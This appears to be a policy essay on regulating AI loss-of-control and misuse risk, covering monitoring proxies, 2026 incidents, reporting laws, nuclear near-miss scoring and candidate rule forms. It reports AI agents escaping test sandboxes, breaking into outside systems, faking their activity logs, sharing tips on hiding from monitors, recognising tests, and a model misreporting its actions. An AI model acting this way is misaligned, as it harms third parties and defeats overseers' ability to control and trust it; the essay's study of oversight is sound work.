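One method is to check whether a plan for controlling a system is complete. Carlucci and colleagues built a composite plan from companies' published frameworks and the law, and found about 50 gaps or questions about consistency. The plan named no person or team responsible for four tasks, including assessing catastrophic risk and pausing or restricting a model. It named someone who could expand a model's deployment but nobody who could cut it back. A company may have assigned these tasks privately, but an inspector can't confirm that from what the company publishes.

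Another method is to look for ways a correct decision could still fail. For example, the safety team might order a shutdown only after the agent has done the damage, because an alert sat in a queue or the order needed several approvals. The plan allowed monitoring to lag by 30 minutes, and an agent that issues a command every ten seconds would issue 180 in that time.

The third method looks for trouble that builds up through ordinary work, even when every safeguard functions as designed. It produced four patterns:

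- Exceptions to the rules accumulate and reviewers get busier, so several safeguards weaken together.
- A new model replaces the old one overnight, while the monitoring still suits the old one.
- The agent writes more and more of the code and tests that reviewers use to judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging it independently.

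None of these patterns requires a misaligned model, but each would make one harder to stop. They also suggest quantities a company could report: the share of agent activity it monitors, the time from an alert to an intervention, the number and age of exceptions to its restrictions, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer. If reviewers can properly examine 200 changes a day and agents go from submitting 150 to submitting 600, two-thirds of the changes will no longer get a proper review, and a regulator could see this shortfall coming months ahead.

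These quantities are well suited to setting thresholds and giving early warning. For example, a rule could require a company to act on serious alerts within five minutes, and an auditor could check its logs. Carlucci and colleagues suggest giving the full data to an auditor in confidence and publishing only summaries, because details of the monitoring could help an attacker.

Gaming is a moderate problem. A company could shorten its response time by raising fewer alerts, or make reviewers look less busy by combining many changes into one. An auditor who sampled the underlying records could catch both.

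These proxies are weakest at predicting loss of control. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they don't know whether any of the four patterns occurs in a real company. They used language models to suggest some of the candidate hazards, and they warn that other analysts might have found different ones. They also declined to rank the hazards, because the data needed to estimate severity and likelihood aren't public. Cutting the response time from 30 minutes to five must reduce the chance of losing control somewhat, but nobody can say by how much. The third method also assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately works around its safeguards.

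### After containment fails

A developer could combine the three kinds of proxy. Tests of ability would show what a model could do, tests of behaviour would show what it tends to do, and operational records would show how likely the company is to stop it. Suppose all three became accurate enough to predict that an AI system would escape its developer's control ten times a year. The risk of extinction would then stay below Russell's looser limit of one in 100 million per year only if each escape had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of ending in extinction.

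None of the proxies measures the chance that an escape can't be reversed. That chance depends on whether, after containment fails, the system can keep defenders out, gain money and computing power, and reach a position from which people can't remove it. Experience with smaller escapes would help only a little. Even if people regained control after 1,000 escapes in a row, the chance that the next one could not be reversed might still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is three million times the limit, so the record would not show that the limit had been met.

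## Using incidents and near misses as evidence

A regulator could learn from contained AI escapes which safeguards fail and how often, but even a thousand such escapes couldn't show that a developer had met an extinction limit. Nuclear regulators also use near misses to estimate the rate of accidents that have hardly ever happened. To do the same, an AI regulator would need a reasonably full record of incidents and a model of how a small failure could become a large one.

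### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, the agents got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the activity inside Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and the company said the agents reached no customer content except five datasets. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that agents had communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in early July.

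CTech, citing Reuters, reported that Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations during tests, in incidents dating back to April. Meta has disclosed break-ins by its own systems. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got round the controls on Australia's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files, though *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports no sign that it reached patient records. *OpenAI's AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets* (Hensley, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that the agent was doing ordinary data-gathering. A sceptic therefore can't dismiss this case as they might the hacking test, by saying that agents with their safeguards switched off did roughly what they were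 built to do. The investigation also covered three other attempts in May and June, none of which seems to have obtained private information.

No one has reported that any of these incidents killed or injured anybody. On Apollo's scale they would all be deviations, the mildest of its three degrees. But they change how misalignment compares with misuse. When Koessler and colleagues contrasted misuse with "rogue AI" in 2024, they had no past rate for rogue AI to cite. As recently as June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed a real case of the loss of control they were trying to detect. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the cybersecurity company Manifold Security now lists 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators didn't intend. That is more than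 the 13 recorded cases Righetti had of people pursuing biological agents over three decades, though the AI incidents were much milder.

People disagree about whether to call the Hugging Face attack "misalignment". California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, calls it the predictable result of careless testing and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. OpenAI describes it as an unintended by-product of models trying to solve a test. Both accounts can be true, because the agents pursued their goal by means nobody had intended and the company gave them the opportunity.

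### What developers must report

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

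- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- People lose control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

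Only the last kind can include a near miss. Legislators limited some of the categories to incidents that cause actual harm in order to meet opponents' objections.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked whether the Hugging Face attack met this definition, which New York and Illinois share. The first three categories don't apply. For the fourth, they thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but in July outsiders didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The hardest requirement to meet was "materially increased catastrophic risk", since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a simpler reason, that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the text,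 because the law excludes only tests designed to provoke deception and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking.

On 10 August, an official from the emergency office told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Later that month, METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which considerably strengthens the case for deception. The official had therefore answered before this evidence was public. The case illustrates Arnold and Llerena's complaint that developers have to report only if certain facts hold, even though often nobody can establish those facts without a report.

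The European rules cover more. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Cybersecurity breaches include cases where a model copies its own weights out of the company.

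| Event | Must the developer report it in California? | Under the EU code? |
|---|---|---|
| An escaped agent disables hospital equipment and injures one patient | Yes | Yes |
| A model copies its weights to an outside server, and nobody is hurt | Only if it deceived its developer and this showed materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes, within five days |
| Agents break into another company, and nobody is hurt | The same condition; officials said no for Hugging Face | Probably, within five days |
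| A firewall blocks an attempted escape | The same condition | Probably not |

The relevant duty in the EU AI Act probably applied to the Hugging Face attack. But the Act's duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, and an unreleased research model drove most of the attack, so OpenAI could argue that the duty didn't apply.

Even a reportable incident produces little data in California. The developer has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the emergency office's first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027. An analyst estimating how close an incident came to disaster would also need to know which safeguards failed and which worked.

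### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began its accident sequence precursor programme in 1979. Reactor operators must report a long list of safety problems, including many that harm nobody. NRC analysts then work out how close each one came to core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and may melt.

The analysts start from a risk model of the plant, which sets out the combinations of failures that would lead to core damage and gives a probability for each failure. They mark as failed whatever failed in the event and leave everything else at its usual probability of failure. The model then gives the conditional probability of core damage, the chance that an event that began this way would have ended in core damage. If a safety system was broken but nothing else went wrong, the score is how much the fault raised the probability of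 core damage while it lasted.

An event counts as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor at one in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC scored this at about six in 1,000.

Suppose a storm cuts a nuclear plant's outside power while one of its two backup generators is under repair. The core will be damaged only if the other generator fails to start (a one in 50 chance) and engineers can't restore power before the batteries run out (one in 20). The event's score is the chance of both happening, 1/50 × 1/20, or one in 1,000, even if the generator actually started at once.

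Now suppose a group of plants has five precursors in 200 reactor-years and no core damage. All these numbers are invented.

| Precursor | Conditional probability of core damage |
|---|---|
| Power cut with one generator under repair | 0.001 |
| Leak in a cooling pipe | 0.0002 |
| Broken emergency pump | 0.00005 |
| Small fire in a cable room | 0.00003 |
| Wrongly set safety valve | 0.00002 |
| Total | 0.0013 |

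The total is the number of core-damage accidents expected from five such events. Dividing it by 200 gives 6.5 in a million per reactor-year, or about one in 154,000. The 3/*n* rule, applied to the absence of accidents alone, would exclude only rates above 1.5% a year, about 2,300 times higher. The near misses therefore give far more information than the clean record. The estimate is still rough, because the power cut accounts for more than three-quarters of the total and an error in that one score would change the result a great deal.

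### Scoring the Hugging Face attack

An AI regulator who copied this method would need to estimate the chance that the Hugging Face attack could have ended in takeover. Suppose takeover would have required four more steps: the agents copy themselves to outside computers, keep defenders out, gain money and computing power, and reach a position from which people can't remove them. An analyst who gives each step a one-in-100 chance gets a score of one in 100 million. Another who gives each a one-in-five chance gets one in 625, which the NRC would call a significant precursor. Nuclear analysts can narrow such a disagreement by looking up how often generators fail to start, but no equivalent records exist for these four steps.

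The method works better if the end point is a casualty threshold. Suppose agents break into 100 outside networks a year, 2% of those networks run hospitals, 5% of the hospital break-ins interrupt care, and 2% of the interruptions kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Each break-in then has a 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.02, or one-in-50,000, chance of crossing the threshold, and the 100 together give a chance of about one in 500 per year. These numbers are invented too, but analysts could get some evidence for the rates of interruption and mass casualties from criminal attacks on hospitals. The share of networks that run hospitals is harder to estimate, because agents don't choose targets at random. The ones that attacked Hugging Face did so because they expected to find the test answers there.

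The nuclear method also relies on equipment that fails by chance and changes slowly. A generator's breakdown isn't timed for when the other generator is under repair, but a misaligned system might wait for a moment when its monitors were weak. A failure rate from ten years ago can still be informative about a similar pump today, while a score for the models of July 2026 may be out of date within months because their successors will be better at each of the four steps.

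### Incidents per what?

The NRC can calculate incidents per reactor-year because the number of running reactors is public. Few AI companies publish comparable figures. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That would be a rate of about one in 125 if there were 10,000 test runs, but about one in 1.25 million if there were 100 million. A regulator would also need the number of runs to tell whether a rise in incidents means that agents are getting harder to control or only that companies are running more of them.

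For two of the cases above, the total number of runs or sessions is known, so a rate can be calculated. The AI Security Institute's figures give a rate of about 8% of runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15%. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,006 test sessions, or about one organisation broken into per 47,000 sessions, according to *OpenAI Uncovers Rogue AI Agents Hacking Outside Its Network* on the investor site SentiSense.

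The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 4,000, but they don't measure how much safer one group of models is than the other. The institute counted unsanctioned actions of any kind, while Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations. Anthropic's models could reach the internet only because of a configuration mistake, and many of the sessions may not have given them that access. To get comparable rates, a regulator would have to define what counts as an incident and what counts as an opportunity for one. The Hugging Face attack, for example, could be counted as one incident, 700 participating agents or about 17,600 recorded actions.

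### Incidents that nobody reports

According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by the time of the lawsuit, at most about a third of the number it allegedly admitted to. If that is right, a rate estimated from the public record would have been too low by a factor of about three or more. No court has tested these claims, and losing control of an agent in a test is not the same as a successful attack.

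Some incidents go unreported because of how a company classifies them. Security Arsenal (2026), a security vendor, writes that OpenAI didn't disclose its agents' takeover of a German wiki because it had classified the episode as misalignment rather than a security breach. Others go unreported because the company hasn't noticed them. California says that OpenAI learned of the July attack from Hugging Face. The 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring has fewer incidents to report.

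Comparisons between companies are therefore unreliable. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's complaint that the lawsuit singles the company out for a problem every major lab has identified. The complaint may be self-serving, but it is a fair point about the data. KQED noted in July that silence from other developers didn't mean they had no such incidents. A company that searches its logs and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither, and a lawsuit over the results gives other companies a reason not to publish.

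Trends in disclosed incidents are also hard to interpret, because disclosure policies change. On 16 September, OpenAI published a policy of disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. By 1 October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Disclosures would have risen steeply that autumn even if the agents had behaved exactly as they did in spring.

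### What small incidents say about takeover

Even a complete count of small incidents could be a poor guide to large ones if the two have different causes. Before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, managers were reassured by a falling rate of personal injuries such as trips and cuts, which had little to do with the risk that a tower would overflow with fuel.

The 2026 incidents have more in common with an AI takeover than a minor workplace injury has with an explosion. Agents escaped containment, cooperated and hid some of what they did, and a takeover would probably involve all three. The incidents also show how well companies respond. According to California, an OpenAI agent escaped during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before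 human reviewers stepped in.

The published accounts of the incidents describe agents looking for test answers and statistics, not lasting power over people. Capable, badly supervised software that would never attempt a takeover might also behave this way. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that AI systems will attempt a takeover in the next decade. If a year of incidents like 2026 was 90% likely given a future attempt and 60% likely without one, the incidents should raise that estimate from 5% to about 7%. Two people who started with very different estimates would still disagree widely.

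This record is therefore better evidence about containment than about extinction. A regulator can use it to learn how often agents escape and how long people take to notice. The companies evidently found it informative, since they paused some of their work afterwards. But it includes no case of people trying and failing to regain control of a system.

### Finding incidents from public sources

A regulator doesn't have to rely only on what companies choose to report. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cyber security and arms-control intelligence, and identified 12 kinds of trace that an uncontrolled AI system might leave. They give priority to three ways of looking:

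- Collect conversations that users post online and search them for deception or defiance. They report that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has documented hundreds of incidents this way.
- Search internet infrastructure records for unexpected connections or copies of a system.
- Compare what a system tells its operators with what it actually does.

They are most confident in monitoring traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. An agent that depends on such a model must contact one of these companies each time it reasons about its next step. The obstacle is that independent monitors mostly can't see this traffic, though the cloud companies can. Bollinger and colleagues likewise rate detecting self-copying as hardly feasible from outside but highly feasible with a regulator's powers.

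A few months later, outsiders showed that the general approach can work. Fortune (2026) reported that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on the German wiki. The agents swapped tips there on cheating and on hiding from human monitors, and when moderators began deleting the pages, one agent directed the others to a backup. Researchers then traced similar activity to at least 12 more websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). At that point OpenAI had published details only of the Hugging Face attack.

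The agents were easy to trace, however. About half of the wiki accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. An agent trying to avoid detection would choose a less revealing name, and a human prankster could choose one that referred to OpenAI. Public searches are therefore likely to find careless agents and miss careful ones, so they are useful for counting ordinary failures but not for warning of a takeover. They also miss anything that stays inside a company's network. Bollinger and colleagues accept that open sources can't detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that there are fewer outside traces when people run agents on their own machines.

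Catalogues of news reports are easier to compile but less reliable. One catalogue entry, the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that describes breaches at outside companies and then states that no agents left OpenAI's network, two claims that are hard to reconcile. News reports also come late and leave out most of what a precursor analyst needs. In Manifold's list, the median delay before disclosure was 70 days, and companies fully explained the root cause in only about 14 of the 59 cases (24%).

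Arnold and Llerena propose a broader duty to report that would close some of these gaps. Developers would have to disclose anything likely to change officials' understanding of the risk, such as unexpected behaviour or a failed safeguard, even if nobody was hurt and the model was for internal use only. To keep the burden low, companies could file many of these reports periodically and combine them anonymously. Periodic filing seems sensible for minor incidents. But the nuclear method scores each event separately and couldn't be applied to combined reports, so the regulator should at least receive the individual records in confidence.

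Open sources could then be used to check how complete those records were. Suppose a company reports 80 incidents, and outside researchers independently find 30, including 20 on the company's list. The company's list contains two-thirds of the incidents the researchers found. If it contains the same share of all incidents, the true total is about 120. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The estimate would be too low if both lists mostly contained the same conspicuous incidents, and neither list would include incidents in which an agent had hidden successfully from everyone.

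## Choosing a rule when the probability cannot be measured

Even a complete record of AI incidents would leave the probability of a takeover unknown. A regulator who still has to write a rule can choose among several kinds, some of which do not require knowing that probability.

| Form of rule | What an inspector checks | How it fails | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit | Whether the estimated risk is below the limit, and how the company made the estimate | Companies produce low estimates | Casualty thresholds |
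| "As low as reasonably practicable" | Whether the company has skipped any safeguard it could reasonably afford | All the available safeguards may be inadequate | Casualty thresholds, and extinction goals in part |
| Limit on marginal risk | How much a model adds to the danger from other tools | The baseline rises with each release | Casualty thresholds |
| Burden of proof on the developer | Whether the evidence supports the developer's argument for safety | Reviewers accept weak arguments | Both |
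| Red line | Whether a company has done, or a model can do, a forbidden thing | The line is in the wrong place or goes out of date | Extinction goals, and the clearest kinds of misuse |
| Independent audit | Whether the company followed some other rule | The other rule is vague, or the auditor wants to be rehired | Both |

### Numerical limits and low estimates

A company that has to stay below a numerical limit benefits from a low estimate, and it can get one by lowering several inputs to a misuse model. Suppose an honest estimate of an AI model's added risk of a mass-casualty attack is one in 2,000 per year, and the limit is one in 5,000. The estimate is the product of four factors, such as the number of attackers and their chance of success. If the company lowers each factor by a quarter, which is well within the uncertainty, the estimate falls to about one in 6,300 and the AI model passes.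 Koessler and colleagues warn that the process can lend a convenient answer a "veneer of plausibility". One remedy they suggest is to require companies to use more, and more varied, outside assessors.

A company can also exploit the scope of a limit. American rules for rocket launches used to limit the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast separately, at 30 in a million each. They later set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the permitted total about the same. If an AI rule set a separate limit for each type of biological attack, a company that listed ten pathogens would get ten allowances.

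Koessler and colleagues mainly reply that a limit can inform a decision without determining it. Crossing the limit might oblige the company to run more tests, or to notify its board or a regulator with veto power. Companies have less reason to understate the risk if a high estimate leads to a review rather than a ban. But this also weakens the limit, especially if the veto belongs to a board that wants the product released, so it makes more sense to give the veto to the regulator.

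That reply works for misuse, where a regulator can make its own estimate and dispute the company's. It doesn't work for extinction, because the regulator would have no reliable estimate to show that the company's was too low.

### "As low as reasonably practicable"

British safety law regulates risk with two limits instead of one. Under a framework that grew out of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, a risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. If the risk is below the lower limit, the company need do no more. Between the limits, the company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and may stop only when the cost of a further safeguard would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

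Suppose a better filter on biology questions costs $6 million a year and would prevent an expected 0.2 deaths a year. If the regulator values preventing a death at $10 million, the benefit is $2 million a year, a third of the cost. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the filter, but a regulator who considers a cost grossly disproportionate only when it is at least ten times the benefit would require it.

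The calculation fails for extinction because nobody can say, even roughly, how much a safeguard reduces the probability. A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 expected lives, worth $80 billion, so the company must adopt it. If the same safeguard cuts the chance by only one in ten billion, it saves 0.8 of an expected life, worth $8 million, and the cost is 125 times the benefit.

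An inspector can still compare companies' safeguards. OpenAI's new monitoring for its most capable training runs takes about 20% more computing power, so an inspector could ask a rival without such monitoring why 20% is too much. They would have to agree that the monitoring helps, but they wouldn't need to know the probability of extinction. The comparison can't show that a company using every known safeguard is safe enough. For factories, the upper limit on risk deals with that problem, but nobody can tell whether an AI system is above an upper limit for extinction.

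Koessler and colleagues also cite critics who say ALARP is vague, encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation. The vagueness is a bigger problem for AI than for factories, because there are few past decisions about AI to show what counts as gross disproportion.

### Marginal risk and sinking standards

A limit on marginal risk is appealing for misuse because keeping a new model off the market saves few lives if a terrorist can already get the same help from a rival's model. Koessler and colleagues prefer marginal limits wherever AI worsens an existing danger, but they want the increase measured in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

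A moving baseline causes trouble here, as it does in uplift trials. Suppose each new model may raise an attacker's chance of success by up to 10% over the best model already available. Ten releases in a row that each add the full 10% would multiply the chance by 2.6 (1.1¹⁰) without any company breaking the rule. The problem gets worse if companies may also include in the baseline the models they *expect* from competitors. Koessler and colleagues fear that each company would then behave recklessly partly because it assumed the others would. Fixing the baseline to one year's tools prevents this.

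Marginal risk is a much worse standard for misalignment than for misuse. An attacker who has one capable model gains little from a second, but a second misaligned system is another system that might escape. A developer therefore cannot justify releasing a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's.

### Safety cases and the burden of proof

A regulator can require the developer to argue that a system is safe, rather than estimate the risk itself, and can hold the developer responsible for any missing evidence. The developer usually makes this argument in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before anyone proposed them for AI.

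In *Taking control*, a set of proposals addressed to Britain's AI Safety Summit, Miotti (2025) argues that companies' safety frameworks let developers continue until an auditor shows that a model is dangerous. He wants developers of the larger systems to show beforehand that those systems are safe. When the probability is unknown, who bears the burden of proof can decide the outcome. Without convincing evidence either way, a model goes ahead under the companies' frameworks but stops under Miotti's proposal.

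Some of Miotti's examples of evidence would be much easier for an inspector to check than others. A company might show that getting round a model's safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000, which outside hackers could test. It might also have to show that the model can't autonomously deceive people, which is far harder to check. Miotti concedes that in practice experts don't know how to demonstrate safety of this kind.

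OpenAI has adopted part of the idea. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which came out on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, lists several requirements that an inspector could check:

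- Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the case, and the training team has to answer it.
- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time.
- Auditors get enough access to verify the case.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November a model needed one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before public release.

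These procedures don't determine how strong the argument must be. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so a reviewer still needs some idea of what risk is acceptable. A company policy quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* has the same gap, since it requires an "affirmative case" that the company has reduced the risks from misaligned goals to "acceptable levels".

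The sharpest criticism comes from Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Since nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, he expects reviewers to fall back on unprincipled judgements and, under commercial pressure, to give dangerous models official approval. Reviewers might also favour some companies over others. He adds that a review at release comes too late and wouldn't stop anyone from stealing a model or the methods behind it.

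Requiring a safety case before training, as OpenAI suggests, partly answers the complaint about timing, but the complaint about judgement is harder to answer. A planned standards body for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might produce common criteria, but the companies would then be writing the criteria they have to meet. A drafter can reduce this problem by listing observations that invalidate any safety case, however persuasive the rest of it is.

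### Red lines

A red line forbids something outright, so nobody has to estimate the risk in each case. Miotti proposes a global ban on training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, except at a single international institution. An inspector would only need to count operations. But that cap is a tenth of the amount at which European regulators presume systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold, so outside that institution it would ban every model above either threshold. Miotti accepts that the cap would also need to be revised regularly, because better methods let developers build more capable models with the same computing power.

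Westover would rather restrict what companies do with their models. One of his stopgaps is a ban on using any AI model made after January 2026 for AI research and development. An inspector could check which models a company's researchers use and when each was made. The date is arbitrary, but the ban would slow AI research whether or not anyone can measure how dangerous a given model is.

Governments would find some lines easier to agree on than others. Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes a September 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, ranked several by feasibility. He considered a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons, the most feasible, followed by compulsory testing before release and then a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves. The order runs roughly from misuse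 to misalignment, which suggests that governments would agree last on the lines most relevant to takeover.

Limits on AI's abilities also depend on a good measure of those abilities. Late in 2026, the heads of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. The proposal's preferred measure is perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make its system much more capable without its perplexity getting closer to a limit.

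An inspector can check a rule about conduct without knowing the probability of extinction. For example, OpenAI now believes that it should train frontier models with no live internet access. If that were a rule, an inspector could test it by trying to connect to the internet from the training environment. The probability of extinction would still be unknown, but an agent that can't reach the internet has fewer ways to cause harm.

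### Independent audit

An audit checks compliance with another rule. DLA Piper (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the only American AI law that requires a third-party audit. Under the bill's text from the Illinois General Assembly, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. The law firm Wilson Sonsini confirms that auditors get access to unredacted documents, although the developer can impose security restrictions.

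The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describes any material deviations. An audit could catch a company that promised to test for loss of control and didn't. But if the company promised only to consider the risk carefully, the auditor would have little basis for concluding that it failed to do so.

The developer also chooses the auditor. Payment can't depend on the findings, but an auditor may want to be hired again the next year. A federal discussion draft would reduce this conflict of interest by having the government license and oversee auditors. Annual audits are also slow compared with model development. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing its predecessor, so a developer could release and replace several models between audits. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outside evaluators continuous access like an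 employee's, including offices and company laptops. These evaluators could find problems much sooner, but the promises are voluntary.

### A two-part rule

No single form of rule suits both targets, so a drafter could use a different one for each. In the illustrative rule below, the casualty figure comes from the state laws and the other numbers are invented.

**Part A: misuse**

1. Each year the regulator publishes two figures: how many mass-casualty attacks people are likely to attempt, and their chance of success with the tools of 2023.
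2. The developer and three assessors chosen by the regulator estimate how much the model multiplies that chance, and what share of attackers would get past its safeguards.
3. The limit is one additional attack in 200 years with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. If the whole range of estimates is below the limit, the developer may release the model. If the central estimate is above it, the developer may not. Otherwise the regulator decides.

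**Part B: loss of control**

1. The rule covers any model that can complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The developer needs an approved safety case, with a dissent report, before it gives such a model to its employees, and again before it releases the model to the public.
2. The regulator must reject the case if agents take unauthorised actions in more than one in 500 realistic test sessions, if an agent has escaped its test environment and the developer can't explain how, or if the company takes more than five minutes to act on serious alerts.
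3. Otherwise, independent reviewers judge whether the evidence supports each main claim. If they can't tell, the model's access stays as it is.

Part A fixes the baseline and doesn't let the developer set two of the four factors, so companies have less room to skew their estimates and standards can't all fall together. Part B doesn't use a probability of extinction. Eight hours is well within what current tests can measure reliably. The test in Part B must also allow for models that recognise tests, so the regulator divides the measured rate by the share of tests the model didn't recognise. This cautiously assumes that the model always behaves well when it knows it is being tested.

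### One release decision

Suppose a company wants to release a model that writes software and runs errands online. The regulator's figures for the year are ten attempted attacks, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of success without AI. The assessors think the model multiplies that chance by 2.5, with a range from 1.2 to 5, and that 20% of attackers would get past the safeguards. The central estimate of additional attacks is

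10 × 0.001 × (2.5 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.003 a year

which is below the limit of 0.005. At the top of the range it is 0.008, so the regulator has to decide. The company could avoid the wait by improving its safeguards until only one attacker in ten gets past them, which brings the top of the range down to 0.004. Suppose it does so. Under Part A alone, the model would go on sale.

Under Part B, the company runs 20,000 test sessions, and the agent takes unauthorised actions in 60 of them, or 0.3%. The agent recognised 20% of the sessions as tests, so the adjusted rate is 0.375%. This is nearly twice the maximum, so the regulator rejects the safety case.

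The company retrains the model and runs the tests again. Ten sessions now go wrong, a sixfold improvement. But the model recognises 80% of the tests, so the adjusted rate is 0.05% ÷ 0.2, or 0.25%. The regulator rejects the case again because the company can't show that the model behaves better rather than just recognising more tests.

The company then builds new tests from records of real office work, and the model recognises only a quarter of them as tests. It takes unauthorised actions in 16 of 20,000 sessions. The adjusted rate is about 0.11%, with the 95% interval reaching about 0.17%, which is still below the maximum. The company has therefore gained from making its tests more realistic, and a regulator would want it to have that incentive.

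The reviewers next read the dissent report, whose author argues that the company's monitors depend on the model's written reasoning, and that retraining may have taught the model to leave its plans out of that reasoning. If the company has no test that addresses this, its claim about monitoring fails and the model stays off the market. Under a rule that put the burden of proof on the regulator, the model would have reached the market despite the same gap in the evidence.

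The real GPT-6.1 Astra also overstepped its authority in internal tests. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that it was also worse than its predecessor at telling users truthfully what it had done. Sam Altman said withholding the model was part of the normal course of business, since it wouldn't have been good for users. Part B would have applied the same standard to a company that expected users to like such a model.

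Nobody could derive Part B's maximum of one in 500 from a tolerable probability of extinction, so a company that passes hasn't shown that its model meets any extinction limit. The rule will also keep some harmless models from people they would have helped. It controls only the access that a developer grants, so it wouldn't stop thieves who copied the model during training from using it. A drafter would have to add a security standard that applies before training begins.
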